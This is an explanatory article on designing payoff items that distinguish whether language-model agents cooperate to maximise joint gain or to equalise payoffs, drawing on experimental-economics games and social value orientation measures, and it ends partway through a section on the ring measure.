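# Measuring whether language-model agents cooperate for joint gain or for equal division

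## Why a cooperative choice does not reveal its motive

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions. Such agents increasingly act for people in settings where their choices affect what others get, such as dividing a budget, sharing computing time or bargaining over a price. Researchers therefore test whether the agents cooperate, mostly using small games from experimental economics and psychology that people have played for money since at least the 1960s.

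Tests of cooperation usually measure a cooperation rate, the share of moves in which the agent cooperated. This rate does not show why the agent cooperated. An agent may cooperate to maximize the players' total payoff or to make their payoffs equal. Both aims lead to the same move in the most common games but to different moves in many real tasks, so someone deploying an agent cannot tell from a high cooperation rate which aim it will follow in those tasks.

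"Motive" in this context means the rule that best accounts for an agent's choices. It implies nothing about feelings or conscious intentions.

### The agent and the game

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that writes the prompts, calls the model and processes its answers. In game experiments the harness is often simple, and the models typically receive a script as their prompt and have no tools or added reasoning steps.

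Affonso (2026) used a typical set-up in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which 25 models played 38 games. The prompt for one of these games contains the points for each combination of moves, the number of rounds and the moves so far. The model chooses between two options, labelled with arbitrary letters, by replying with one of the letters. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up for a six-player game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, with a program that read each move from the last line of the reply. In both studies the model receives only text, and the experimenter gets back a move, sometimes with a written explanation.

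The standard game for this purpose is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) gives the game's general form as an ordering of four payoffs. A player receives the most for defecting against a cooperator, less for mutual cooperation, less still for mutual defection, and the least for cooperating with a defector. The payoffs 8, 6, 2 and 0 fit that ordering.

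| Agent's move | Other's move | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Joint gain | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Own payoff is what the choosing agent receives, joint gain is the sum of all players' payoffs, and the payoff gap is the absolute difference between two players' payoffs. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 6, so joint gain rises by 4. An agent that considers only its own payoff in a single round therefore defects.

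A joint-gain seeker picks the option with the largest sum, and mutual cooperation has the largest sum in the table, 12. An equality seeker picks the option with the smallest gap between payoffs, which is zero under mutual cooperation. The gap is also zero under mutual defection, so an agent that considered only the gap would be indifferent between the two. Any slight preference for higher payoffs breaks the tie in favour of cooperation. Both kinds of agent then cooperate when they expect their partner to cooperate, so a test made up of such games gives them the same score.

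### Other routes to the same move

At least four other motives produce cooperation in this game. For example, an agent may care only about the other player's payoff. Cooperating raises that payoff from 0 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 8 if the other player defects. An agent may instead follow the lowest-payoff rule (maximin) and choose the option whose worst-off person gets the most. Against a cooperator, the lowest payoff is 6 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. An agent may also reciprocate, cooperating when it expects cooperation and defecting when it expects defection.

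A fourth possible motive is self-interest over several rounds. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. Defecting now gains the agent 2 but reduces its payoff by at least 4 in every later round, so a purely selfish agent cooperates until the end is near. Affonso found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and in more than 54 per cent of rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, which was the last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds. Future returns cannot explain that cooperation, but its motive is still unclear. The model's written reasoning mentioned both fairness and mutual benefit, which are roughly the two aims that need separating, and Affonso could not rule out that the model does not reason backwards from the end of the game.

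A self-interested agent may cooperate even in a single round if it believes its partner is nearly a copy of itself. With the payoffs above, it earns more on average by cooperating if the chance that its partner will make the same move is more than two thirds. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that a Gemini model with high reasoning effort defected when the stated similarity between the players was below 50 per cent and cooperated when it was above. These choices maximized the model's own expected payoff in that game.

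The table below sets out what each motive recommends in a single round, depending on what the agent expects from its partner.

| Motive | Expects cooperation | Expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Joint gain | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Equality | Cooperate | Defect |
| Other's payoff alone | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Lowest-payoff rule | Cooperate | Defect |
| Reciprocity | Cooperate | Defect |

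An agent may also give an answer because it looks good. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review evidence that people in anonymous one-off games follow their own standards of right and wrong as well as responding to the money at stake. Relabeling an option can shift their choices even when every payoff stays the same. Capraro and Perc also describe an experiment in which people dividing money heard from third parties what others would approve of. The participants became more generous only when their choices were public. Language models may plausibly have a similar tendency, since developers train them partly on human approval of their answers, but this evidence is about people, so the tendency in models needs its own test.

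Some cooperation may be unrelated to payoffs. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, six players hold 40 units each and may put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone may lose what they have kept, with a probability that the experimenters set. Four of the five models contributed even when that probability was zero. Joint-gain seeking cannot explain this, because each contribution protected nobody and reduced the total. Huynh and colleagues call such behaviour a default. They point out that a prompt which states a group target and a number of rounds may suggest an equal split, and that a model which just reproduces that split will look cooperative. Having copies of one model play each other does not help distinguish a fixed rule from a response to the stakes, since both can produce the same record of play.

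### Two weights for two aims

A formula with two weights makes the problem exact:

U = (1 − w)·own + w·other − g·gap

U is the value of an outcome implied by the agent's choices, and the agent picks the option with the higher U. The weight w, from 0 to 1, is the share of the agent's concern that goes to the other player's payoff. The equality weight g is the value lost for each unit of the gap between the two payoffs. When w = 1/2 and g = 0, U is half the joint gain, so the agent is a pure joint-gain seeker. As g grows, the gap outweighs everything else and the agent becomes an equality seeker. When both weights are 1/2, U is exactly the lower of the two payoffs, so for two players the lowest-payoff rule is an even mixture of seeking joint gain and seeking equality.

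Economists have used similar formulas for people since the 1990s, and Capraro and Perc list the main ones. Ledyard's 1994 version adds a multiple of the others' payoffs to one's own. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 version subtracts a penalty for inequality, with one weight for being behind and another for being ahead. The formula above uses a single g for both cases, but w makes them differ in strength, because the other's payoff has a weight of w + g when the agent is ahead and w − g when it is behind.

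Those two expressions determine the agent's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 8(1 − w) − 8g, so the agent cooperates whenever w + g exceeds 1/4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 8w − 8g and defecting is worth 2, so the agent cooperates only when w − g exceeds 1/4.

When an agent cooperates with a partner it expects to cooperate, we can therefore infer only that w + g > 1/4. This inequality holds for the joint-gain seeker with w = 1/2 and g = 0, for an equality-minded agent with w = 0 and g = 1/2, and for every mixture of the two. Repeating the game a thousand times gives a more precise cooperation rate but yields the same inequality.

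An agent's response to a defector separates joint-gain seekers, who cooperate, from equality seekers, who defect. But defection does not identify equality seeking, because reciprocators defect too. In a simultaneous game, the experimenter also has to know what the agent expected. If the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q, it cooperates when w + g(2q − 1) exceeds 1/4, so an equality seeker that doubts the other player will cooperate can defect just as a selfish agent would. Decomposed games remove the effect of these expectations, because one person chooses between pairs of payoffs and the other makes no move.

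The weights describe a model's choices in a given test and may not be fixed properties of the model. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change how the formula ranks the options. But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), rescaling the payoffs changed how often models cooperated.

### The same problem in experiments with people

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, had 96 students in Zürich play a prisoners' dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Each student chose a first move and a response to each move the other player could make. As second movers, 36 students matched the other player's move and nine always cooperated. When moving first, 92 per cent of those who matched cooperated, as did 78 per cent of those who always cooperated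 second and 29 per cent of those who always defected second. Students who cooperated as first movers therefore followed quite different rules as second movers.

Even the full set of choices did not reveal the students' motive. Miettinen and colleagues compared six models of what the students might care about and counted the share of observations compatible with each. A model in which students cared only about their own payoff fitted about 28 per cent, and one based on aversion to unequal payoffs fitted about 60 per cent. Models based on a concern for total welfare that depends on who is ahead, on reciprocity, and on a preference for acting as one would want everyone to act each fitted 82 or 83 per cent. The models differ in how many free parameters they have, and a more flexible model fits more choices by construction, so the raw shares are only a first comparison. They do show that choices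 in a prisoner's dilemma can do little to distinguish between the leading explanations.

The average level of cooperation can also hide a mixture of motives. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, let people choose how much to cooperate and varied how much each unit of cooperation benefited the other player. When the benefit was larger, more people cooperated fully and fewer refused altogether, which points to a concern for joint gain. But at every benefit level, a substantial group cooperated at exactly half.

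Psychologists measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own. According to *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, earlier measures were not explicitly designed to distinguish seeking joint gain from seeking equality. Those measures have the same limitation when researchers apply them to language models.

### Where the two aims part

Published cooperation rates for language models vary widely, from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent in Affonso's data. Two models with the same rate may still behave differently in use. Budget allocation, one of the settings that Huynh and colleagues name for agents acting on people's behalf, is a simple example.

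Suppose two departments share a budget, and each has an agent to negotiate which of two plans to fund. Under the equal plan, each department gets work worth 60. The other plan buys equipment that mainly the first department can use, and yields work worth 110 to the first department and 40 to the second. Compared with the equal plan, it raises the joint gain from 120 to 150 and the payoff gap from 0 to 70.

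Two joint-gain seekers agree on the equipment plan and two equality seekers agree on the equal plan, but one agent of each kind would disagree, even though they would have cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma above. For an agent with w = 1/2, the equipment plan is worth 75 − 70g and the equal plan is worth 60, so the agent prefers the equipment plan when g is below about 0.21 and the equal plan when g is above it. The prisoner's dilemma cannot show which side of this threshold an agent is on, because an agent with w = 1/2 cooperates with a cooperator at any g ≥ 0.

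Neither choice is a malfunction. An organisation that owns both departments loses 30 whenever its agents insist on equality. If the second department joined on the understanding that the two would share equally, an agent that maximises the total breaks that understanding and leaves that department 20 worse off. The person deploying the agent has to know which choice it will make, so a test has to include cases like this one, where the option with the larger total also has the larger gap between the departments.

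## Choosing payoffs that set joint gain against equality

The choice between the equal plan and the equipment plan is a separating item, meaning that joint gain and equality recommend different options. A test needs several of these, because in any single choice between two people's payoffs, some motives favor the same option. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, explain that reducing inequality also raises the lowest payoff when the chooser would be ahead, and improves the chooser's position relative to the other person when the chooser would be behind. An equality seeker therefore looks like a follower of the lowest-payoff rule when ahead and like a competitive person when behind.

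Combining choices of both kinds solves the problem. Items in this section are decomposed games unless otherwise noted. Each pair of numbers gives the chooser's payoff first.

### What has to vary

The sum and the gap must vary separately across items. If the option with the larger sum always has the smaller gap, the test has the same fault as the prisoner's dilemma. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, found this fault in the games that economists had used to support theories of inequality aversion. In those games, any sacrifice that helped another player and raised the total payoff also reduced inequality, so every helpful choice could be explained by a preference for either joint gain or equality.

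With two people, a set of items needs some unequal options that favour the chooser and some that favour the other person, so that the sum of the payoffs and the gap between them don't together determine the chooser's own payoff. That payoff is half of (sum + gap) when the chooser is ahead and half of (sum − gap) when the chooser is behind. If the chooser is always ahead, only the first formula applies, and the sum and the gap determine the chooser's payoff.

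Researchers can use a computer to search for good payoffs. *Inequalities between Others Do Matter* (2016) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate sets of items and keeps the best ones, to find the set that would estimate the weights in one model with the least error. The paper notes that items chosen this way are not necessarily good for distinguishing that model from its rivals. To learn which motive an agent follows, researchers should first write down what each motive predicts for each item.

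### Three items and six motives

Suppose the agent makes three choices between an equal option, (60, 60), and an unequal one, which is (90, 50) in the first choice, (50, 90) in the second and (65, 95) in the third.

| Option | Joint gain | Payoff gap | Lowest payoff | Own payoff minus other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 60) | 120 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| (90, 50) | 140 | 40 | 50 | +40 |
| (50, 90) | 140 | 40 | 50 | −40 |
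| (65, 95) | 160 | 30 | 65 | −30 |

All three are separating items, since the payoffs in each unequal option have a larger sum and a larger gap between them than those in (60, 60). Each of six motives would produce a different pattern of equal (E) and unequal (U) choices. An agent seeking relative advantage picks the option where its own payoff exceeds the other's by the most.

| Motive | Against (90, 50) | Against (50, 90) | Against (65, 95) |
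|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | U | U | U |
| Equality | E | E | E |
| Own payoff | U | E | U |
| Other's payoff | E | U | U |
| Lowest-payoff rule | E | E | U |
| Relative advantage | U | E | E |

All three items are necessary because removing any one makes some goals lead to the same choices. Without (90, 50), the choices are the same for joint gain and the other's payoff, for equality and relative advantage, and for own payoff and the lowest-payoff rule. Without (50, 90), they are the same for joint gain and own payoff, and for the other's payoff and the lowest-payoff rule. Without (65, 95), they are the same for equality and the lowest-payoff rule, and for own payoff and relative advantage.

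Three choices between two options can produce eight patterns, and two of them, UUE and EUE, fit none of the motives. An agent with either pattern prefers (50, 90) to (60, 60) but prefers (60, 60) to (65, 95), even though (65, 95) gives both people more than (50, 90). No values of w between 0 and 1 and g ≥ 0 can produce these preferences, so they indicate error or an influence other than the payoffs.

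The check is weak when an agent sees each item only once, because an agent choosing at random would produce one of the six meaningful patterns three times in four. If the experimenter runs four versions with different amounts, a random agent has about a 0.15 per cent chance of matching the same motive in all four. Repeating the items this way is less likely to reveal a fixed habit. An agent that always picks the first option will look like a perfect equality seeker if the equal option always comes first, so the experimenter must also vary the order.

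An agent with mixed motives can also make the same choices as an agent with a single motive. An agent with w = 0 and g = 0.3 cares mainly about its own payoff and somewhat about the gap. It values (60, 60) at 60, (90, 50) at 78, (50, 90) at 38 and (65, 95) at 56. It therefore chooses UEE, just like an agent seeking relative advantage. Replacing (65, 95) with (75, 105) distinguishes the two agents. The mixed agent values the new option at 66 and takes it, while the competitive agent still rejects it because it would end up 30 behind.

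### Item sets that hide a motive

The most common fault is using a constant-sum task, in which a fixed total is divided. The standard example is the dictator game, where one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who starts with nothing (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*). People most often give nothing or half.

Such a task cannot measure joint-gain seeking, because every division has the same sum. A pure joint-gain seeker is indifferent between the divisions, so adding even a slight concern for equality leads to an equal split. An agent with w = 1/2 and g = 0.01 is almost a pure joint-gain seeker, yet it splits the money equally, exactly as an outright equality seeker does.

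Tests of language models often use this format. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model divide $100 by replying with the number of dollars the other player gets. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses pots of $5 to $15. Varying the size of the pot shows whether generosity depends on the stakes, but in each choice the total is still the same however the model divides it.

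*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* also includes a version in which the other player receives only a quarter of what the model gives up. The total payoff now depends on how much the model gives, and is highest when it gives nothing. Giving nothing also maximizes the model's own payoff, so this version separates joint gain from equality but not from selfishness. Adding a version in which the gift triples separates joint gain from selfishness too. The table shows how much of the $100 a model with each motive would give up.

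| Other player receives, per dollar given up | Own payoff | Joint gain | Other's payoff | Equality or lowest-payoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $80 |
| $1 | $0 | Any amount | $100 | $50 |
| $3 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $25 |

Only a player who maximizes joint gain switches from giving nothing to giving everything as the multiplier rises. Equalizing payoffs and maximizing the lowest payoff still lead to the same choice, because the worse-off player gets the most when both receive the same amount. A model that gives $50 at every multiplier follows none of these motives and is probably repeating the familiar half-and-half answer.

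#### Own payoff held fixed

Some experimenters give the chooser the same payoff in both options, for example (60, 60) against (60, 100), to remove self-interest from the choice. Joint gain then equals the other person's payoff plus a constant, so a joint-gain seeker and a purely generous agent always make the same choice. A mostly selfish agent that considers the other person only to break ties also takes (60, 100). This pattern is common in people. In one experiment that Engelmann and Strobel review, 60 per cent of the participants whom the researchers could classify followed this pattern.

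Fixing the agent's own payoff also means that the experimenter can see whether it prefers joint gain or equality but not, as *Inequalities between Others Do Matter* points out, how much of its own payoff it would give up. It is useful to add games in which one choice gives the agent slightly less. Engelmann and Strobel changed the chooser's payoff by one or two Deutschmarks in some of their three-person games and found little change in the choices, which suggests that tie-breaking between equal payoffs did not explain their results.

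#### The chooser always ahead

In another experiment in Engelmann and Strobel's survey, people chose between getting 20 pounds while another person got nothing and an equal option that gave each of them x pounds, with x running from 0 to 20. A selfish person switches to the equal option only when x reaches 20, while someone who wants the largest joint gain switches at 10, where both options total 20 pounds.

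But a partly equality-minded person with w = 0 and g = 1/2 also switches at 10. As in the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperating partner, the choices depend only on w + g, so adding more values of x only measures that sum more finely. Separating the two weights also requires items in which the chooser is behind, where choices depend on w − g.

#### A respected set with a gap

Charness and Rabin's two-person dictator choices separate motives much better than the standard dictator game does, but they fail to separate one pair. The table shows their six different choices, rewritten with the chooser's payoff first.

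| Choice | Larger sum | Smaller gap | More for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | (400, 750) | (400, 400) | (400, 750) |
| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | (375, 750) | (400, 400) | (375, 750) |
| (200, 800) or (0, 0) | (200, 800) | (0, 0) | (200, 800) |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | (500, 700) | (500, 700) | (500, 700) |
| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | (600, 600) | (600, 600) | (600, 600) |
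| (800, 0) or (400, 400) | Same | (400, 400) | (400, 400) |

Joint gain and equality conflict in the top three rows, as Charness and Rabin needed to test theories of inequality aversion. But the option with the larger sum is also better for the other person in every row except the last, where the sums are equal. An agent that cared only about the other person would therefore look like one that sought joint gain.

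*General Social Agents* (2025) used six of Charness and Rabin's choices to tune AI agents on three motives: efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. The choices can separate those three, but any concern for the other person's payoff alone would count as efficiency. Adding a choice such as (60, 60) against (90, 50), where the larger sum favours the chooser, would separate the two.

### Controls within the payoffs

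In the three-item example, the unequal option always contains the largest single number, so an agent that picks the option with the biggest number chooses UUU and looks like a joint-gain seeker. Agreement items, in which the equal option also has the higher joint gain, detect this. For example, one item can offer (60, 60) or (95, 15), and another (60, 60) or (15, 95). A selfish agent takes (95, 15) and a purely generous one takes (15, 95), but only an agent picking the biggest number takes both.

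Some agreement items should be easy, with all six motives recommending the same answer, such as (60, 60) against (40, 50). In others the right answer should be unequal, such as (70, 65) against (30, 50), so that preferring matching numbers does not help. An agent that often fails these items has not understood the payoffs, and its other choices are weak evidence of its motives.

Matched pairs of agreement items can also reveal a concern for equality. In two of Charness and Rabin's choices, the chooser can give up 100 to raise the other person's payoff by 400. When this left both people with 600, 73 per cent did so, but only 33 per cent did when it left the chooser with 500 and the other person with 700. Joint gain rises by 300 in both cases, so joint-gain seeking alone cannot explain the difference.

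#### Near-equal options

Identical numbers are easy to spot, and an exactly equal split may appeal to people for its own sake. Engelmann and Strobel suggest this as one reason why more people equalize payoffs when an exact split is available than choose the closest alternative when it is not. Experimenters can test for this by replacing (60, 60) with (62, 58) in some runs and (58, 62) in others. The sum is still 120, and all six motives still predict the same patterns. If an agent moves from EEE to UUU after this change, its earlier choices depended on matching numbers rather than on small gaps. *Sparks of Rationality* has a version of this control, perhaps by accident. It allows only whole dollars, so six of its eleven pots have no exact half.

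Eek and Selart (2009), in *The choice between allocation principles*, studied whether people choose equality because it is simple or because it seems fair. Participants divided a company's training money, and one option gave 2,950 to each side while another gave 3,190 and 3,450. For some participants the two sides were different work groups, and for others they were the same group in two successive years. As Eek and Selart had predicted, equality was more attractive when two groups were involved and when participants were asked which division was fairest. The larger total was more attractive across years and when participants were asked which division was best. The two-year version is also a good control for language models. Only one group receives the money, so an agent that still picks the equal amounts cannot be seeking equality between people.

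#### Graded costs of equality

A single separating item shows which side of one threshold an agent is on. A ladder of these items repeats the choice, each time raising the joint gain the agent gives up by choosing the equal option. In the ladder below, the equal option is always (60, 60), and the two payoffs in the unequal option always differ by 40.

| Joint gain lost by choosing (60, 60) | Chooser ahead | Chooser behind | With w = 1/2, takes the unequal option if g is below |
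|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (80, 40) | (40, 80) | 0 |
| 10 | (85, 45) | (45, 85) | 0.125 |
| 20 | (90, 50) | (50, 90) | 0.25 |
| 30 | (95, 55) | (55, 95) | 0.375 |
| 40 | (100, 60) | (60, 100) | 0.5 |
| 50 | (105, 65) | (65, 105) | 0.625 |

In the bottom row, equality leaves both people worse off. An agent that still chooses it either weights equality very heavily or ignores the amounts. The ladder also reduces the risk of being misled by the choice of alternative. Engelmann and Strobel mention an early experiment in which 76 per cent of people chose to split $20 equally when the only other option was to keep $18 of it. When people could choose any division of a fixed sum, only about a fifth split it equally.

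Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, built a complete test from two such ladders. In his experiment, the equal option always paid each person 10 euros. The unequal options paid the other person 13 euros in one ladder and 7 in the other, while the chooser's payoff rose from 8 to 12 euros in steps of one. Because the unequal option pays the chooser more at each step, a consistent person switches to it at most once per ladder. Four of 96 people failed this check.

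Kerschbamer's test puts joint-gain seekers and altruists in one category, and with these amounts they make the same choices. Both take every option that gives the other person 13 and refuse every option that gives the other person 7. Joint-gain seekers do so because the sum is at least 21 in the first case and at most 19 in the second, compared with 20 for 10 each. Longer ladders, which Kerschbamer proposes as an extension, separate the two types. At (6, 13) the sum is only 19, so a joint-gain seeker prefers 10 each, while someone who cares only about the other person still chooses (6, 13).

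The test assumes that a person's attitude to the other's payoff depends on who is ahead but not by how much. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, tested this assumption in people and found that it generally holds. It may not hold in language models, so a ladder for them should use at least two sizes of gap between the two payoffs.

#### Rescaled and shifted amounts

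Rescaling payoffs has changed how often models cooperate in strategic games, so researchers should test the same items at several payoff scales before treating the weights on joint gain and equality as stable.

A different control adds 100 to every payoff, which turns (60, 60) against (90, 50) into (160, 160) against (190, 150). The differences in sum and gap stay the same, so the formula predicts no change. But the chooser's share of the total in the unequal option falls from 64 to 56 per cent. Engelmann and Strobel distinguish theories of inequality based on differences from theories based on shares, and an agent that judges by shares should find the shifted option less unequal. If the agent rejected the original unequal option but accepts the shifted one, the gap in points may be the wrong measure of what it avoids. This evidence is indirect, because an agent that cares less about each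 extra point as amounts grow could also change its choice.

### Judging a published set of items

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much a published claim depends on the payoffs. It reports that Gemma, Google's language model, is more averse to inequality than people are, based on the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Gemma accepted any positive offer, and its estimated aversion to getting more than the other player was 0.542.

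In the terms used here, aversion to being ahead is w + g, and accepting even tiny offers implies only that w is at least about as large as g. Both findings are consistent with w = 0.27 and g = 0.27, but also with w = 0.5 and g = 0.04, which is close to pure joint-gain seeking. A proposer must also consider which offers the other player will refuse, so its offers may not reflect its own preferences at all. This game therefore cannot establish the claim about inequality, though the claim may be true.

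The same check works for any set of items. Write out the sum, the gap and each person's payoff for every option, mark what each motive would choose, and then ask:

- Do any two motives predict the same choices throughout? If so, no number of repetitions will separate them.
- Does the total differ between the options? Without that, the study can make no claim about joint gain.
- Do the separating items include some with the chooser ahead and some with the chooser behind?
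- Does the option with the larger sum sometimes cost the chooser something and sometimes benefit it?
- Did the agent pass the agreement items, and does the study report the results?
- Does the equal option ever appear without two identical numbers, and at more than one cost?
- Do the choices stay the same when the amounts are rescaled or shifted?
- Can the other person affect the outcome? If so, the choices also reflect what the agent expects that person to do.

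## Decomposed games and what each version can separate

Psychologists used decomposed games for decades before anyone gave them to language models, so a test designer can start from several existing sets. Some of these sets have no items that separate joint gain from equal division, and others have such items but are usually scored in a way that hides the result.

The psychologist D. G. Pruitt developed decomposed games in work of 1965 and 1967 as another way of presenting the prisoner's dilemma. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, explain that Pruitt doubted how well the usual matrix represents real life, because it attaches payoffs to combinations of moves, while people more often attach value to single actions. He therefore gave each move its own pair of payoffs, one for the player who makes it and one for the other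 player. A player's total is the sum of what both moves give them.

In Pruitt's games, both players still made moves. Other psychologists, including Messick and McClintock in 1968, used choices between pairs of payoffs to study motives. Motives are easier to identify when the other person makes no move, because fewer of them can apply. Hartman (1972), in *The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, counted at least five motives for defecting. This design rules out two of them, limiting the risk from the other player's move and trying to influence that player's choices.

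### One matrix, many decompositions

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector gets 8 from a cooperator, who gets 0. For any value of t, the same matrix results if cooperating gives the player t and the other person 6 − t, while defecting gives the player 2 + t and the other person −t. For example, a player who defects against a cooperator gets (2 + t) + (6 − t) = 8, and the cooperator gets t − t = 0. A matrix can be decomposed this way if and only if the two payoffs for matching choices have the same sum as the two payoffs for differing choices, as they do here (6 + 2 = 8 + 0).

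The table treats each decomposition as a single choice by one person. The last column gives the condition for cooperating under U = (1 − w)·own + w·other − g·gap.

| t | Cooperate | Defect | Payoff gaps | Type of item | Agent cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 7) | (1, 1) | 8 and 0 | Separating | w − g > 1/4 |
| 0 | (0, 6) | (2, 0) | 6 and 2 | Separating | w − g/2 > 1/4 |
| 1 | (1, 5) | (3, −1) | 4 and 4 | Gap is the same | w > 1/4 |
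| 3 | (3, 3) | (5, −3) | 0 and 8 | Agreement | w + g > 1/4 |

Cooperating always yields a joint gain of 6 and defecting yields 2, so a joint-gain seeker cooperates in every row. An equality seeker defects in the first two rows and cooperates in the last. A researcher who used only the choice between (3, 3) and (5, −3) would learn no more than from a prisoner's dilemma with a cooperating partner, even though the item is a decomposed game.

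Cooperating also lowers the chooser's payoff by 2 and raises the other person's by 6 in every row. An agent with g = 0 therefore makes the same choice throughout, and any change between rows must come from concern about the gap or from how the numbers look. For example, negative payoffs may affect the choice if the agent dislikes losses. Adding a constant to every payoff in a row removes them. Adding 3 to the last row gives (6, 6) against (8, 0), which is the choice facing a player who knows that the partner will cooperate. Adding 1 to the first row gives (0, 8) against (2, 2), the choice facing a player who knows that the partner will defect. These two decomposed games cover both cases, and the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

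This only works if the agent evaluates each pair by itself. An agent that assumes the other person is also choosing between the pairs, and adds the payoffs from both choices, faces the prisoner's dilemma again. The instructions should therefore state that the other person makes no choice.

### How people played different decompositions

Pruitt had people play three decompositions of one game and compared them with the ordinary matrix. According to Keiffer and Deutsch, one decomposition produced less cooperation than the matrix, and cooperation in it fell quickly over the rounds. The other two produced more cooperation than the matrix. It rose steeply and stayed high in one, and rose more slowly to the same level in the other. Pruitt suggested that players might be reacting differently to each other's actions or developing different goals during the game.

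Keiffer and Deutsch ran a similar experiment with a different matrix. The figures below are for people whose supposed partner was a program that always cooperated. Payoffs are in cents, and each average comes from six people.

| Presentation | Cooperate | Defect | Type of item | Cooperative choices in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | | | | 17.2 |
| Decomposition A | (0, 10) | (10, −20) | Agreement | 5.7 |
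| Decomposition B | (−10, 20) | (0, −10) | Separating | 8.5 |
| Decomposition C | (10, 0) | (20, −30) | Agreement | 26.2 |

Joint-gain seeking cannot explain these differences, because cooperating always lowers the player's payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 30. Equality does not explain them well either, because it favours cooperation in both A and C, yet A had the lowest average and C the highest. Keiffer and Deutsch guessed that defecting in C looked too greedy, since the player takes 20 while the other loses 30, but they had no data to test this. The result also depended on the partner. When the program copied the player's previous move, people cooperated in 13.5 rounds of C and 21.7 rounds of the matrix game.

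Pincus and Bixenstine (1977) asked whether decomposing a game changes behaviour by revealing information or by hiding it. They showed some people both the matrix and a decomposition, and others only the decomposition. Their results suggested that the decomposition reveals something people do not readily see in the matrix. A language model may also respond differently to two presentations of the same game, so researchers should check for a difference before pooling its answers.

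### The triple-dominance measure

Zhang, Deng and Zhu (2017), in *How do individuals evaluate and respond to pro-equality decision makers?*, call the triple-dominance measure the most widely used test of social value orientation. It has nine items, each with three options. Eek and Gärling (2008), in *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations*, give this example.

| Option | Self | Other | Joint gain | Payoff gap |
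|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Individualistic | 560 | 300 | 860 | 260 |
| Competitive | 500 | 100 | 600 | 400 |

A person who picks the same kind of option at least six times belongs to that type, and anyone else is unclassifiable. The rule leaves most people who choose at random unclassified, but about one in eight would still get a label.

The prosocial option has the largest sum, the smallest gap, the highest payoff for the other person and the highest minimum payoff, so any of four motives can produce the label "prosocial". Under the formula, an agent prefers (500, 500) to (560, 300) when w + g is above about 0.23, so the measure has the same limit as a prisoner's dilemma with a cooperating partner.

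The standard instructions also ask people to imagine that the other person faces the same nine choices, so that each person's total depends on what both choose. This reintroduces the problem of expectations about the other's behaviour. The labels are also only moderately stable. In an experiment in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, 32 of 46 people got the same label a week later.

Zhang and colleagues changed the measure so that equality no longer gave the largest sum. In one item they lowered the equal option from (470, 470) to (370, 370) and left the individualistic option at (520, 300). The individualistic option now has the larger sum and is also best for the chooser, so a joint-gain seeker and a selfish person both take it. The change also means that choosers give up 150 instead of 50 when they pick equality, so if people choose equality less often, they may be avoiding that larger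 loss.

### The ring measure

The ring measure is based on treating a pair of payoffs as a point on a plane, with the chooser's payoff on one axis and the other person's on the second. A person's motive is a direction in that plane. Griesinger et al. describe such a model, in which one parameter gives the relative weights on the two payoffs. Pure selfishness is at 0 degrees, along the chooser's axis. Equal weighting is at 45 degrees, and caring only about the other person is at 90.

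In Liebrand's 1984 version, the options lie on a circle, and each of 24 items offers two neighbouring points. The researcher adds up what the person allocated to themselves and to the other person, then calculates the angle of the resulting vector. The vector's length shows how consistent the choices were.

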